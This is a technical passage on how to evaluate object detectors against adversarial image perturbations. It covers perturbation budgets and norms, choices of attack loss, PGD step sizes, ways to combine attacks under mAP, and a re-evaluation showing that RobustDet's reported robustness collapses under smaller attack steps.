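Resizing an image after the attack can remove most of the attack's effect. AFOG, an iterative attack introduced in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), learns which parts of an image to perturb most. Winter and colleagues ran it against DETR with a maximum change of 30. The attack resizes each image before perturbing it, and at that size DETR's mAP was 13.2, compared with 80.3 on clean images. When they resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.6, recovering about four fifths of the loss.

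A likely reason is that shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. If the software enlarges a 500 × 375 photograph to 1067 × 800, each original pixel becomes about 4.5 pixels, which the attacker can alter separately. Shrinking the image again averages these alterations, so those with opposite signs largely cancel.

Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG from their benchmark because of this fragility. The score of 66.6 is not evidence that DETR is safe, because the attack did not account for the second resizing. An attacker who knows about that step can include it in the gradient calculation. Zhang and Wang did something similar when they used 300 × 300 images to generate attacks on a YOLO detector that takes 416 × 416 inputs. They placed a differentiable resizing step in front of the network so that the gradient passed back through it to the smaller image.

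Whether to apply the budget to the original image or the resized copy depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who uploads a photograph controls the original file, so the evaluator should apply the budget there and include resizing in the attack. Perturbing the resized copy is convenient for comparing defences at a fixed input size, but it makes the stronger assumption that the attacker can access the detector's internal input. In either case, the perturbation should not change any border of zeros, because the border is not part of the photograph.

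### One symbol, several meanings

The same value of ε can allow very different changes in different attacks. In EBAD (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023, *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*), ε limits the total change. In CAA (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021, *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*), it limits only the change in each step, so the total can grow much larger. In OSFD (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*), ε is defined as a limit on the total change, but Winter and colleagues measured a change of 7 with ε set to 5. In Phantom Sponges, which adds one fixed pattern to every image to create false detections, ε controls the L2 norm. In RAP, ε is the minimum PSNR in decibels, so a larger value means a weaker attack.

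Winter and colleagues measured the perturbations on the VOC 2007 test images. The table gives averages on the 0–255 scale, in order of the largest change to any value:

| Attack | Setting of ε | Largest change (L-infinity) | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD (made on YOLOv3) | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
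| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| Phantom Sponges | 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

With the budget set to 10 for both attacks, CAA lowers a standard YOLOv3's mAP to 12.3 and EBAD lowers it to 22.0. However, CAA's largest change is more than four times EBAD's, so these scores are not a fair comparison of the two attacks. An evaluator should therefore compute the largest difference between each attacked image and its original, and check it against the intended budget, rather than rely on the setting in the attack's code.

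### L-infinity, L2 and LPIPS

The relative size of the perturbations in the table also depends on how they are measured. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. In this norm, CAA at 10 is only 14% larger than EBAD at 10, because few of CAA's changes come close to the maximum.

An L2 limit allows an attacker to concentrate the changes in a small area. In a 300 × 300 image, changing every channel value by 8 gives an L2 norm of about 4,157. Within the same limit, the attacker could instead turn a black patch of 9 × 9 pixels white, which anyone would notice. The L2 norm also grows with image size when the change per pixel stays the same, so an L2 limit is hard to interpret without the image's dimensions.

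LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is meant to follow human perception more closely. It passes both images through a classification network, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the internal features the network produces for each. A higher score means the images look more different. Winter and colleagues recommend LPIPS as the best measure of visibility, citing earlier work in which such feature distances matched human judgements better than traditional measures. They also suggest that L2 is a better limit for attacks than L-infinity because L2 tracks LPIPS more closely.

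Their data only partly support their claim that lower L2 consistently goes with lower LPIPS. Sorting the table by L2 puts the LPIPS scores almost in order, whereas sorting by L-infinity does not. But Phantom Sponges is an exception, with a higher L2 and a lower LPIPS than CAA at 30. The comparison also covers only four attacks, and three of the seven rows come from EBAD.

Their main example against L-infinity is OSFD, which has the smallest maximum change but a higher LPIPS than EBAD with a maximum change of 10. However, they computed OSFD's L2 and LPIPS after resizing the attacked images back to their original dimensions. On a 500 × 375 image, changes of at most 7 cannot produce an L2 norm above 5,250, yet the average for OSFD is 8,256. The measurements therefore probably include blur from resizing as well as the perturbation. Measuring clean images resized the same way would show how much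 of the difference comes from the attack.

The evidence on which perturbations people can see is weaker still. Winter and colleagues report that perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 are hard to see and that those above 0.3 leave visible artefacts, but they call this "purely empirical" and leave a proper study to others. For CAA at 30, the mean LPIPS is 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting can produce a perturbation that is hard to see in one photograph and obvious in another.

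L-infinity is still the most practical limit for comparing detectors. PGD can enforce it by clipping each value separately, whereas LPIPS has no such simple rule. Most adversarial training for detectors also uses L-infinity. The comparison depends on every detector facing the same set of permitted changes, even if the limit is a poor guide to visibility. A report that claims an attack is hard to see should also give the mean and spread of LPIPS, measured on the attacked images at the size people would view them.

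## Choosing the loss that the attack maximises

An attacker with a fixed budget still has to choose which loss to maximise, and this choice can matter more than the difference between two defences. For example, one adversarially trained detector has an AP50 of 44.4 under an attack on its boxes and 24.0 under an attack on its boxes and classes together.

### Attacking one task or both

The two simplest attacks each use one term of the detection loss. For a detector f and an image x with true classes y and true boxes b, they are

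$$A_{cls}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in S_x} \mathcal{L}_{cls}(f(x'), y, b), \qquad A_{reg}(x) = \arg\max_{x' \in S_x} \mathcal{L}_{reg}(f(x'), y, b)$$

S_x is the set of images within the budget, and PGD approximates the maximum. A third attack maximises the total loss, 𝓛_cls + 𝓛_reg, which plain adversarial training also uses.

When PGD maximises the total loss, it uses only the sign of that loss's gradient. Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient of the classification loss is +3 and that of the regression loss is −1. Their sum is +2, so PGD raises the value, even though this lowers the regression loss. If the detector's developers had multiplied the regression loss by 10, the sum would be −7 and PGD would lower the value instead. The attack therefore depends on weights chosen for training, and it may mostly attack one task. In SSD, that task is probably classification, because Dong and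 colleagues found that A_cls raised the classification loss much more than A_reg raised the regression loss.

### Why an attack on one task damages the other

Zhang and Wang measured how much attacking one task harms the other on a standard SSD, using one PGD step with a budget of 8. They took the detector's raw predictions, before non-maximum suppression, and kept those whose default box overlapped a true object by more than 0.5. They computed how many of these predictions had the right class and how well their boxes fitted the objects. A_cls and A_reg each lowered both measures.

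The likely cause of this result is the backbone, which supplies features to both tasks. A perturbation that distorts these features to spoil the labels also spoils some of the information the detector needs to place its boxes. Non-maximum suppression cannot explain the result, because the measurement came before that step.

*LipSSD* found a related effect in SSD models trained for robustness, with a limit on how quickly their output can change with the input. Changing a temperature parameter in the classification loss made these models more robust and less accurate, or the reverse. *LipSSD* reports the same trade-off under A_reg, although the parameter does not appear in the box loss, and suggests that the parameter changes the features the backbone learns.

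Non-maximum suppression links the tasks a second time because it uses both scores and boxes. If A_cls lowers the score of the best-fitting box on a dog, it may keep a neighbouring box that fits worse. If A_reg pushes two boxes on the same dog apart, they may no longer overlap enough to count as duplicates, and the detector reports two dogs.

### When one object or class dominates

One object can dominate the total loss because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Cross-entropy equals −log p, where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the object's true class, so it rises from 0.7 when p is 0.5 to 4.6 when p is 0.01 and 13.8 when p is one in a million. An attack can therefore keep raising the total loss by lowering p for an object that the detector already misclassifies.

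Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, analyse a problem with maximising cross-entropy in semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's raw score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the true class. This is 0.1 for a correctly classified pixel with p = 0.9 and 0.99 for one that the attack has already pushed down to p = 0.01, so pixels that are already wrong tend to have the most influence on the attack's next step. A detector that applies cross-entropy to thousands of boxes has the same problem.

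To train CWAT, Chen and colleagues use the class-wise attack, A_cwa. It maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{cwa} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big(\min\{l_{cls,j},\beta\} + \min\{l_{reg,j},\beta\}\Big)$$

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of default boxes matched to objects of class c, and β is a cap, set to 6. Once p falls below about 0.0025, the classification loss exceeds 6 and the capped loss stops growing. Its gradient is then zero, so the next PGD step works on the other objects. The cap shares a drawback that Croce and colleagues describe for a similar technique in segmentation. A prediction can become correct again while the attack ignores it, so the attack may alternate between ignoring that prediction and attacking it.

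Dividing by n_c stops a class with many objects from dominating the loss. Suppose an image shows nine people and one dog, each matched to one default box. In an unweighted sum, the dog contributes one tenth of the terms. In A_cwa, the dog has a weight of one half, and each person has a weight of one eighteenth.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of this weighting on an adversarially trained SSD, using the VOC 2007 test images and 10 PGD steps. The detector's mAP was 22.9 under an attack with the cap but without class weights, and 20.3 under A_cwa. AP fell from 31.7 to 22.0 for dining tables and from 16.2 to 10.0 for cats, but barely changed for cars and rose from 9.5 to 10.9 for chairs. Since mAP weights every class equally, an attack that also weights them equally usually lowers it further.

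Two attacks called A_cwa can still use different losses. Li and colleagues write the loss with a weight for each object but no cap. Chen and colleagues' formula sums over matched boxes only, which leaves it unclear how background boxes are treated. A report should specify whether there is a cap and how background boxes are treated.

### Which loss does the most damage

Li and colleagues ran all three attacks, each with a budget of 4, on their adversarially trained COCO detectors. Each detector started from a ResNet-50 backbone pre-trained either on clean ImageNet images or, by other researchers, on attacked images. The table gives AP50.

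| Detector | Backbone pre-training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Clean | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Adversarial | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | Clean | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| FCOS | Adversarial | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | Clean | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | Adversarial | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

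A_reg makes all of these detectors look much more robust than they are. With adversarially pre-trained backbones, AP50 is 15 to 20 points higher under A_reg than under the most damaging attack. A_reg can also hide the effect of a defence. Adversarial pre-training raises DN-DETR's score by 9.3 points under A_cls but by only 0.2 under A_reg, so an evaluator who ran A_reg alone would conclude that the pre-training made almost no difference.

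One reason is that AP50 tolerates badly placed boxes. A box 100 pixels wide can slide sideways by 33 pixels and still have an IoU slightly above 0.5 with its original position. A_reg does much more harm to AP75, as the earlier results showed. Another reason is that A_reg doesn't directly push the detector to miss objects or to detect objects where there is only background.

This weakness appears only after adversarial training. On standard detectors, A_reg reduced the AP50 of Faster R-CNN from 62.2 to 0.1 and that of DN-DETR from 61.9 to 6.4. An attack that sharply lowers a standard detector's AP50 may therefore still be too weak to test a robust one.

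The most damaging loss also depends on the detector. It is A_cls for Faster R-CNN, by about four points, and A_cwa for FCOS and DN-DETR, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, and on VOC with adversarially pre-trained backbones and a budget of 8. In the VOC results, Faster R-CNN with plain adversarial training scored 32.2 under A_cls and 34.4 under A_cwa, while SSD scored 25.2 and 24.7. An evaluation that used only A_cwa would overstate Faster R-CNN's robustness relative to the other designs.

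The most damaging attack also depends on the metric. At the stricter AP75, A_cwa is the most damaging attack on all three COCO detectors, including Faster R-CNN, which scores 14.0 under A_cwa and 15.1 under A_cls. This is plausibly because A_cwa also shifts boxes, which lowers the score more when the metric requires a close fit. Evaluators should therefore run at least A_cls and A_cwa on every detector and find the lowest score separately for each metric.

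### DAG and RAP

Two older attacks have objectives of their own. Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced, tries to change the label of every region that the detector might recognise as an object. On Faster R-CNN it works as follows:

1. Collect the proposed regions that overlap a true object by more than 0.1 and give its class a score above 0.1. To catch more of them, Xie and colleagues loosened the removal of duplicates, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image.
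2. Assign each region a randomly chosen wrong class.
3. Find the regions that the detector still classifies correctly. For these alone, compute the gradient that lowers the raw score of the true class and raises that of the wrong one.
4. Scale the gradient so that no pixel value moves by more than 0.5, and add it to the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no correctly classified region remains, or for at most 150 rounds.

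Step 3 avoids the problem with the total loss because it drops regions that the detector already gets wrong. DAG reduced the mAP of one Faster R-CNN on VOC from 72.1 to 3.4. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of the same perturbations, mAP stayed at 72.0, so the damage came from their pattern, not their size.

DAG has no fixed perturbation budget. With 150 steps of 0.5, a pixel value could move by up to 75 levels, although the changes in the published example stay below 10. To compare DAG with PGD, an evaluator has to add a projection that keeps DAG's perturbation within PGD's budget.

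Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) attacks the network that proposes regions in two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Li, Tian and colleagues combine two losses, which they apply to proposals that overlap an object and score above 0.4. The label loss lowers the proposals' scores. The shape loss pulls their predicted position and size corrections towards a very large value, 100,000, so that the boxes no longer fit. RAP takes up to 210 steps and stops early if no such proposals remain or if image quality, measured by PSNR, falls below a set limit.

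SSD, FCOS and DETR have no region proposal network, so an evaluator must adapt RAP to attack them. DAG also needs adapting because it works on proposals. The evaluator should report the changes, since a poor adaptation can make the detector look robust. Published DAG scores for similar SSD models differ widely.

Zhang and Wang ran both attacks on SSD with a budget of 8, alongside A_cls and A_loc, their name for A_reg. The table gives mAP on VOC 2007 for five ways of training the detector:

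| Training | Clean | A_cls | A_loc | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| On A_cls (CLS) | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| On A_loc (LOC) | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| MTD | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |
| On the total loss (CON) | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |

DAG lowers the LOC detector's mAP to 17.2, which is 6.5 points below its score under A_cls, so the attacks on the two loss terms missed a serious weakness. RAP adds almost no information. The CON detector even scores higher under RAP than on clean images, so this version of the attack barely affects it. A high score under RAP is therefore weak evidence of robustness, at least for SSD.

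### Training and testing on the same loss

Developers often have the code for one attack and use it for both training and testing. The CLS and LOC rows show that this can be misleading. The detector trained on A_cls has a lowest score of 21.8 over all four attacks, compared with 17.2 for the detector trained on A_loc. But if each were tested only on the attack it was trained on, the A_loc detector would score 26.5 and the A_cls detector 21.8, so the A_loc detector would look more robust by almost five points.

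In these rows, each detector does worse than the other against the attack it was trained on. This is strange, because training on an attack should help most against that attack. Under A_cls, the LOC detector scores 23.7 and the CLS detector 21.8, while under A_loc the CLS detector leads by 5.7 points.

Chen and colleagues list both kinds of detector with the same clean scores, under the names CLS and REG. But under 10 steps of A_cls they report 23.6 for CLS and, as one would expect, a lower score of 14.6 for REG, the detector trained on the box loss. They mention both reimplementing the methods and presenting original results, so it is unclear where these attacked scores come from. Both tables show that training on A_loc leaves a weakness that testing on A_loc does not reveal. This weakness appears under DAG in Zhang and Wang's results and under A_cls in Chen and colleagues'.

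The same risk arises when developers tune a defence. Chen and colleagues trained nine versions of an SSD with different caps on the classification and regression losses in the training attack. A cap of 2 on classification and 6 on regression gave the best mAP under A_cls, 22.6, but only 14.6 under A_cwa. With both caps at 6, the scores were 21.8 and 19.7. A developer who tuned the caps on A_cls alone would have gained 0.8 points under that attack but lost 5.1 under A_cwa.

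### Combining several attacks into one score

Evaluators of image classifiers have a simple way to combine attacks. The usual tool is AutoAttack, which, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it, runs four different attacks with fixed settings. The classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. *Position* (2024), which discusses defences against several attacks at once, writes the general rule for a set K of attacks as

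$$L_{worst} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{T \in K} \ell\big(f(T(x)), y\big) \Big]$$

The maximum is inside the average over images, so an evaluator can pick the worst attack for each image separately.

That does not work for mAP, which ranks the detections from all images in one list. Suppose a test set has one class and two images, with one object in the first image and three in the second, and the detector finds all four without mistakes. A hiding attack on the first image removes the box on its object. A flooding attack on the same image leaves that box in place but adds two false boxes with higher scores than any correct box in either image.

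| Attack on the first image | AP on that image alone | AP on both images |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 0 | 0.75 |
| Flooding | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Although the hiding attack does more damage to the attacked image, the flooding attack lowers AP on the test set more, because its false boxes also rank above the three correct boxes from the other image. If those three boxes had higher scores than the false ones, AP under the flooding attack would be 0.92, and the hiding attack would be more damaging. The most damaging attack on one image therefore depends on the detector's output on all the others.

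No detection study appears to have compared ways of combining attacks under mAP, so the following comparison relies on reasoning and on segmentation results.

The simplest method is to run each attack on the whole test set, compute mAP for each and report the lowest value. This is easy to reproduce, and a real attacker could achieve the same mAP by using the attack that produced it on every image. The reported value may still overstate robustness, because an attacker who used different attacks on different images might lower mAP further.

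Another method is to keep, for each image, the attacked version with the highest total loss, and compute mAP once on the chosen images. MTD already selects its training images this way. The total loss predicts mAP poorly, since one badly misclassified object can dominate it. Selecting by total loss also favours attacks on whichever task has the larger loss. The resulting mAP could be higher than under the strongest single attack, so it should not replace the scores for individual attacks.

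Evaluators could also choose the attack for each image using a score computed on that image alone. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) does this for segmentation and also reports performance per image. For detection, the score would be the AP of a single image, which can select the wrong attack, as the example above shows.

Croce and colleagues faced the same difficulty with mean IoU, the main segmentation metric, which also pools all test images. They start with the attack that gives the lowest score on the whole set. They then go through the images in random order, switching an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall score, and repeat until no switch helps, which usually takes 5 to 10 rounds. The final score cannot be higher than that of the strongest single attack, although it may not be the lowest possible.

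Combining the three attacks sometimes lowered mean IoU meaningfully more than the best single attack did. On one robust VOC model with a budget of 8, the best single attack reduced mean IoU to 38.4, and the combination reduced it to 34.6. With a budget of 4, the combination was no better than the best single attack.

The method should carry over to mAP, but with more computation. Mean IoU needs only running totals of correct and incorrect pixels, whereas in detection, switching the attack on any image changes the ranking of boxes. With three attacks on the VOC test set, one round would take about 9,900 checks, though none requires running the detector again and each affects only the classes detected in that image. Until someone has tested this, the safer main figure is the lowest mAP that any single attack produces on the whole test set, reported alongside the score under each attack.

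Some other measures can be computed for each image separately and then added up. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) defines success rates for different types of attack, such as the share of objects detected in clean images that the detector misses under attack. An evaluator can keep the attack that hides the most objects in each image and add up the results, which gives the exact worst case over the attacks tested. This number ignores false detections, so it can supplement robust mAP but not replace it.

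## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Robust mAP depends on the attack, but what matters for security is the lowest mAP that any permitted set of perturbations could produce:

$$\mathrm{mAP}_{\min}(\varepsilon) = \min_{x'_1 \in S_{x_1},\,\dots,\,x'_N \in S_{x_N}} \mathrm{mAP}(x'_1, \dots, x'_N)$$

Nobody can find the exact minimum mAP of a real detector over all permitted versions of the N test images. An attack picks one permitted version of each image, so the mAP it produces is usually above this minimum and never below it. Measured robust mAP is therefore an upper limit on the minimum. A low score proves that the detector is weak at that budget, but a high score may only mean that the attack was weak.

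Only certification can give a lower limit on robustness, because it proves that no perturbation within a budget can change the result. Li and colleagues note that certified methods for detectors still work only with tiny perturbations. *LipSSD* describes one such method, median smoothing, which runs the detector 2,000 times per image. At a budget of 8, evaluators have only upper limits, so they need ways to tell whether their attack was strong enough.

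### Step size

Detector studies have used three rules for the PGD step size α. The table compares them for a 20-step attack that starts from the clean image and has a budget of 8. The comparison excludes pixel values close to 0 or 255.

| Rule | Step size | Possible final changes to a pixel value | Total movement available |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = ε | 8 | −8, 0 or 8 | 160 |
| α = ε/4 | 2 | −8, −6, −4, ..., 8 (nine levels) | 40 |
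| α = ε/k, with k steps | 0.4 | −8 to 8, at intervals of 0.8 | 8 |

When the step size α equals the limit ε, the first step changes a pixel value by the full ε, and later steps either keep the change at the limit or return it to zero. For example, if ε = 8 and the loss is highest when a certain value rises by 4, the attack moves between changes of 0 and 8 and never reaches 4.

With ε = 8 and a step size of α = ε/4 = 2, the attack reaches a perturbation of 4 levels in two steps. Over 20 steps it can move each value by a total of 40 levels, enough to cross the range from −8 to 8 twice and reverse early steps in the wrong direction.

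Xu and colleagues set the step size α to ε/k, the budget divided by the number of steps. A pixel value therefore reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. If 5 of 20 steps go the other way, the value changes by only 4 levels, half the budget. If the signs were random, the typical change would be only 1.8 levels. Adding steps does not help, because each step becomes shorter.

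Li and colleagues tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4, ε/2 and ε, where ε is the attack budget. They found ε/4 the most damaging, although they do not list the scores for the other three. They report that earlier work on robust detectors had tested only with a step size of ε. A reader could easily miss this, since some papers do not state the step size. Dong and colleagues, for example, specify only 20 steps and a budget of 8. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which benchmarks many existing detectors, reports using a budget of 8, a step size of about 2.6 levels and up to 20 steps for its COCO tests.

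### Step count, random starts and restarts

A single step is not enough to test a detector. Chen and colleagues attacked several SSD models on VOC with one step and with ten steps of A_cls, at a budget of 8:

| Training | Clean | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2 | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| MTD, fast version | 46.6 | 31.1 | 22.1 |
| CWAT | 51.3 | 32.5 | 22.4 |

A one-step attack can rank detectors in the wrong order. On an SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone, the standard detector scored 42.0 and the CWAT detector 40.1 under one step of A_reg. Under ten steps of A_cls, they scored 7.0 and 24.4, respectively.

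The clean image can be a poor starting point, because a defence may flatten the loss around it and leave a gradient that is close to zero or misleading. A random start inside the permitted range helps avoid this, but it does not make up for a large step size. With α = 8, a pixel's perturbation that starts at +3 can only take the values −8, −5, 0, 3 and 8.

A restart repeats the whole attack from a new random point, and the evaluator keeps the version of each image with the highest loss. It is worth computing mAP for each run as well, because the highest loss does not guarantee the lowest mAP. If the runs give clearly different scores, each one is probably stopping short of the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues found that restarts made little difference on small images, but nobody seems to have repeated their test at that scale on detectors. Li and colleagues do not mention restarts, so a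 more thorough attack might lower the scores they report.

A plot of mAP against the number of steps k shows whether the attack ran for enough steps. The curve should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the last point, the attack needs more steps. Every point should use the same step size, which rules out α = ε/k.

A detector's score can stay stable as an attack takes more steps even if the detector is not robust. Dong and colleagues plotted RobustDet's score under attacks of 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps and took its stability as evidence that the defence would generalise. But adding steps could not reveal a weakness that appears only when the steps are smaller.

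### What happened to RobustDet

RobustDet seemed to gain robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. On VOC, Dong and colleagues reported a clean AP50 of 75.4, which was 2.1 points below their standard SSD. Its AP50 was 41.5 under 20 steps of A_cls, 45.2 under the attack on boxes, and 42.4 under A_cwa.

Li and colleagues took the released code and trained model, kept the budget at 8 and changed only the step size, to ε/4. AP50 under A_cls fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 that a standard SSD scored under the same attack. The table lists the published A_cls scores beside all of Li and colleagues' results for SSD.

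| Training | A_cls, as first published | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | A_cwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.2 to 1.8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Plain adversarial training | 18.3 | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 | 20.3 |
| MTD | 29.1 | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 | 19.6 |
| CWAT | 22.4 | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 20.4 |
| RobustDet | 41.5 | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

The new test is unlikely to contain a mistake. RobustDet's clean score matches the published one exactly, so Li and colleagues evidently loaded the model correctly. The standard SSD scored about as low in the earlier studies as it did under the new attack, so the attack is not unusually destructive in general. Both attacks had the same budget, so the lower score replaces the higher one as the upper limit on RobustDet's robustness.

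Li and colleagues trace the failure to RobustDet's discriminator, the small network that mixes the detector's filters. They found that it worked only on large perturbations and that several small updates could easily bypass it. A likely reason is that a first step of 8 is large enough for the discriminator to detect, so the detector switches to its robust filters. After a step of 2, the discriminator may still classify the image as clean, leaving the detector with filters about as fragile as those of a standard SSD. The attack's gradient also passes through the discriminator, so later steps can keep it from detecting the attack.

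Dong and colleagues anticipated attacks on the discriminator and added a training loss to strengthen it. RobustDet scored 41.5 under A_cls with that loss and 37.3 without it. But they evidently used the same large steps in this comparison, so it could not reveal the problem.

Dong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and some later papers still repeat the original figures. Li and colleagues retested only the SSD version on VOC. Dong and colleagues' supplement also reports scores under A_cls of 26.5 for a Faster R-CNN version and 32.3 for one based on YOLOX, another single-pass detector. Nobody seems to have refuted these scores directly, but they come from the same method and are not reliable until someone retests the detectors with smaller steps.

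MTD and CWAT have no discriminator to bypass, and both kept an AP50 of about 20. MTD also trains with single steps of full length ε, so training on large steps does not by itself cause a collapse like RobustDet's.

Even so, neither MTD nor CWAT clearly improved on plain adversarial training. Zhang and Wang had reported a lead of 10.8 points for MTD under A_cls, but in Li and colleagues' test it was 1.1 points behind. Smaller steps are probably only part of the reason, because Li and colleagues also retrained MTD, CWAT and the plain baseline themselves. Their plain baseline had a clean AP50 of 54.8, compared with 38.7 for Zhang and Wang's, so much of MTD's original lead may have come from a weak baseline. The results for Faster R-CNN are similar, at 18.2 for MTD, 19.1 for CWAT and 19.0 for plain training. When both started from an adversarially pre-trained backbone, CWAT gained 2.5 points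 over plain training on SSD but nothing on Faster R-CNN.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack targets the defended detector itself and uses everything the attacker knows about the defence. Li and colleagues assume the attacker knows the training data and procedure, the architecture, the weights and the internal features. They count A_cls, A_reg and A_cwa as adaptive because each follows the gradient of the final loss through the whole detector back to the pixels.

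An attack must follow the full gradient, but that may not be enough. The original attack on RobustDet also had access to the weights, but it failed because its step size didn't suit the defence. An evaluator should therefore work out how the defence operates and design an attack to get around it. For example, if a defence is designed to recognise attacked images, the evaluator should try perturbations that grow slowly.

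Some defences block the gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can replace the compression with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws. An evaluation that skips these adjustments may measure only how well the defence hides its gradient.

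If developers have not released a defended model, an evaluator cannot attack it but can still compare attacks on a shared undefended model. Li and colleagues did this for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and separates individual objects. On the same type of standard model, an earlier study's attack had reduced the main quality score to 12.3, while Li and colleagues' attack reduced it to 1.5. The earlier study therefore probably overestimated how robust its defence was, although this comparison does not show by how much.

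### Attacks transferred from another model

In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one detector, the source, and uses it against another. This simulates an attacker who cannot see the target's weights. It usually does less damage than a direct attack, even when the two detectors are similar. Li and colleagues tested transfer between adversarially trained COCO detectors with two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T. These are the results for DN-DETR with ResNet-50:

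| Source of the attack on DN-DETR (ResNet-50) | AP50 |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 49.1 |
| Other detectors with ConvNeXt-T | 35.3 to 35.9 |
| Other detectors with ResNet-50 | 33.9 to 34.0 |
| DN-DETR itself | 27.7 |

Testing with even the best transferred attack would overstate this detector's robustness by about six points. Transferred attacks did slightly more damage when they came from detectors with the same backbone, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern across their detectors.

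Newer results also suggest that the backbone matters. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* found that perturbations transfer between models with ResNet-50 and the related ResNet-101, though the effect varies greatly from model to model. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to transformer detectors, but its own attack transfers between DETR and DINO, transformer detectors that both use ResNet-50. A transformer detector that does well against attacks made for Faster R-CNN may therefore still be vulnerable to other attacks.

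*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transfer much better than those computed on standard ones. For a demanding transfer test, an evaluator should compute the attacks on an adversarially trained model with the same backbone as the target.

Transfer attacks are also useful for checking a direct attack. A direct attack uses more information about the detector, so it should do more damage. If images made on another detector lower the score further, the direct attack has failed, perhaps because the defence masks the gradient.

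### Precomputed attack images

Some benchmarks distribute attack images that anyone can run through a detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) offers 94,000 images with 94 types of adversarial patch, a conspicuous pattern that covers a small part of the scene. It also uses a common set-up to compare 11 defences, whose earlier evaluations had used different attack methods and patch positions.

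Testing on precomputed adversarial images takes little compute, and every detector is tested on the same pixels. But the images are not adapted to defences developed after them, so in effect they are transferred attacks. The results show only whether a detector withstands those particular images. A high score is especially weak evidence of robustness if the developers also fine-tuned on images from the same attack. A report should present such results separately and not call them robust mAP without saying where the images came from.

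### Why there is no AutoAttack for detectors

AutoAttack's fixed settings spare evaluators of image classifiers many of these choices. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), and it combines four attacks:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises cross-entropy.
- **APGD-DLR** does the same with a loss based on the gaps between class scores.
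- **FAB** searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

Using varied attacks helps because some classifiers resist one attack almost completely, but in Croce and Hein's tests at least one other always worked. Two attacks with similar success rates also often succeed on different images, so counting the worst result for each image lowers the score further.

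RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It also lists the best known accuracy estimate for each defence, because AutoAttack's result is only an upper limit on the defence's true accuracy under attack.

Li and colleagues did not use AutoAttack because it runs slowly on detectors and some of its attacks apply only to classification. FAB, for instance, is designed to change a single label, whereas a detector returns many boxes. AutoAttack can also stop working on an image once the classifier gets it wrong, but an attack on a detector has no such clear end point because, after hiding one object, it can go on to hide others or add false boxes.

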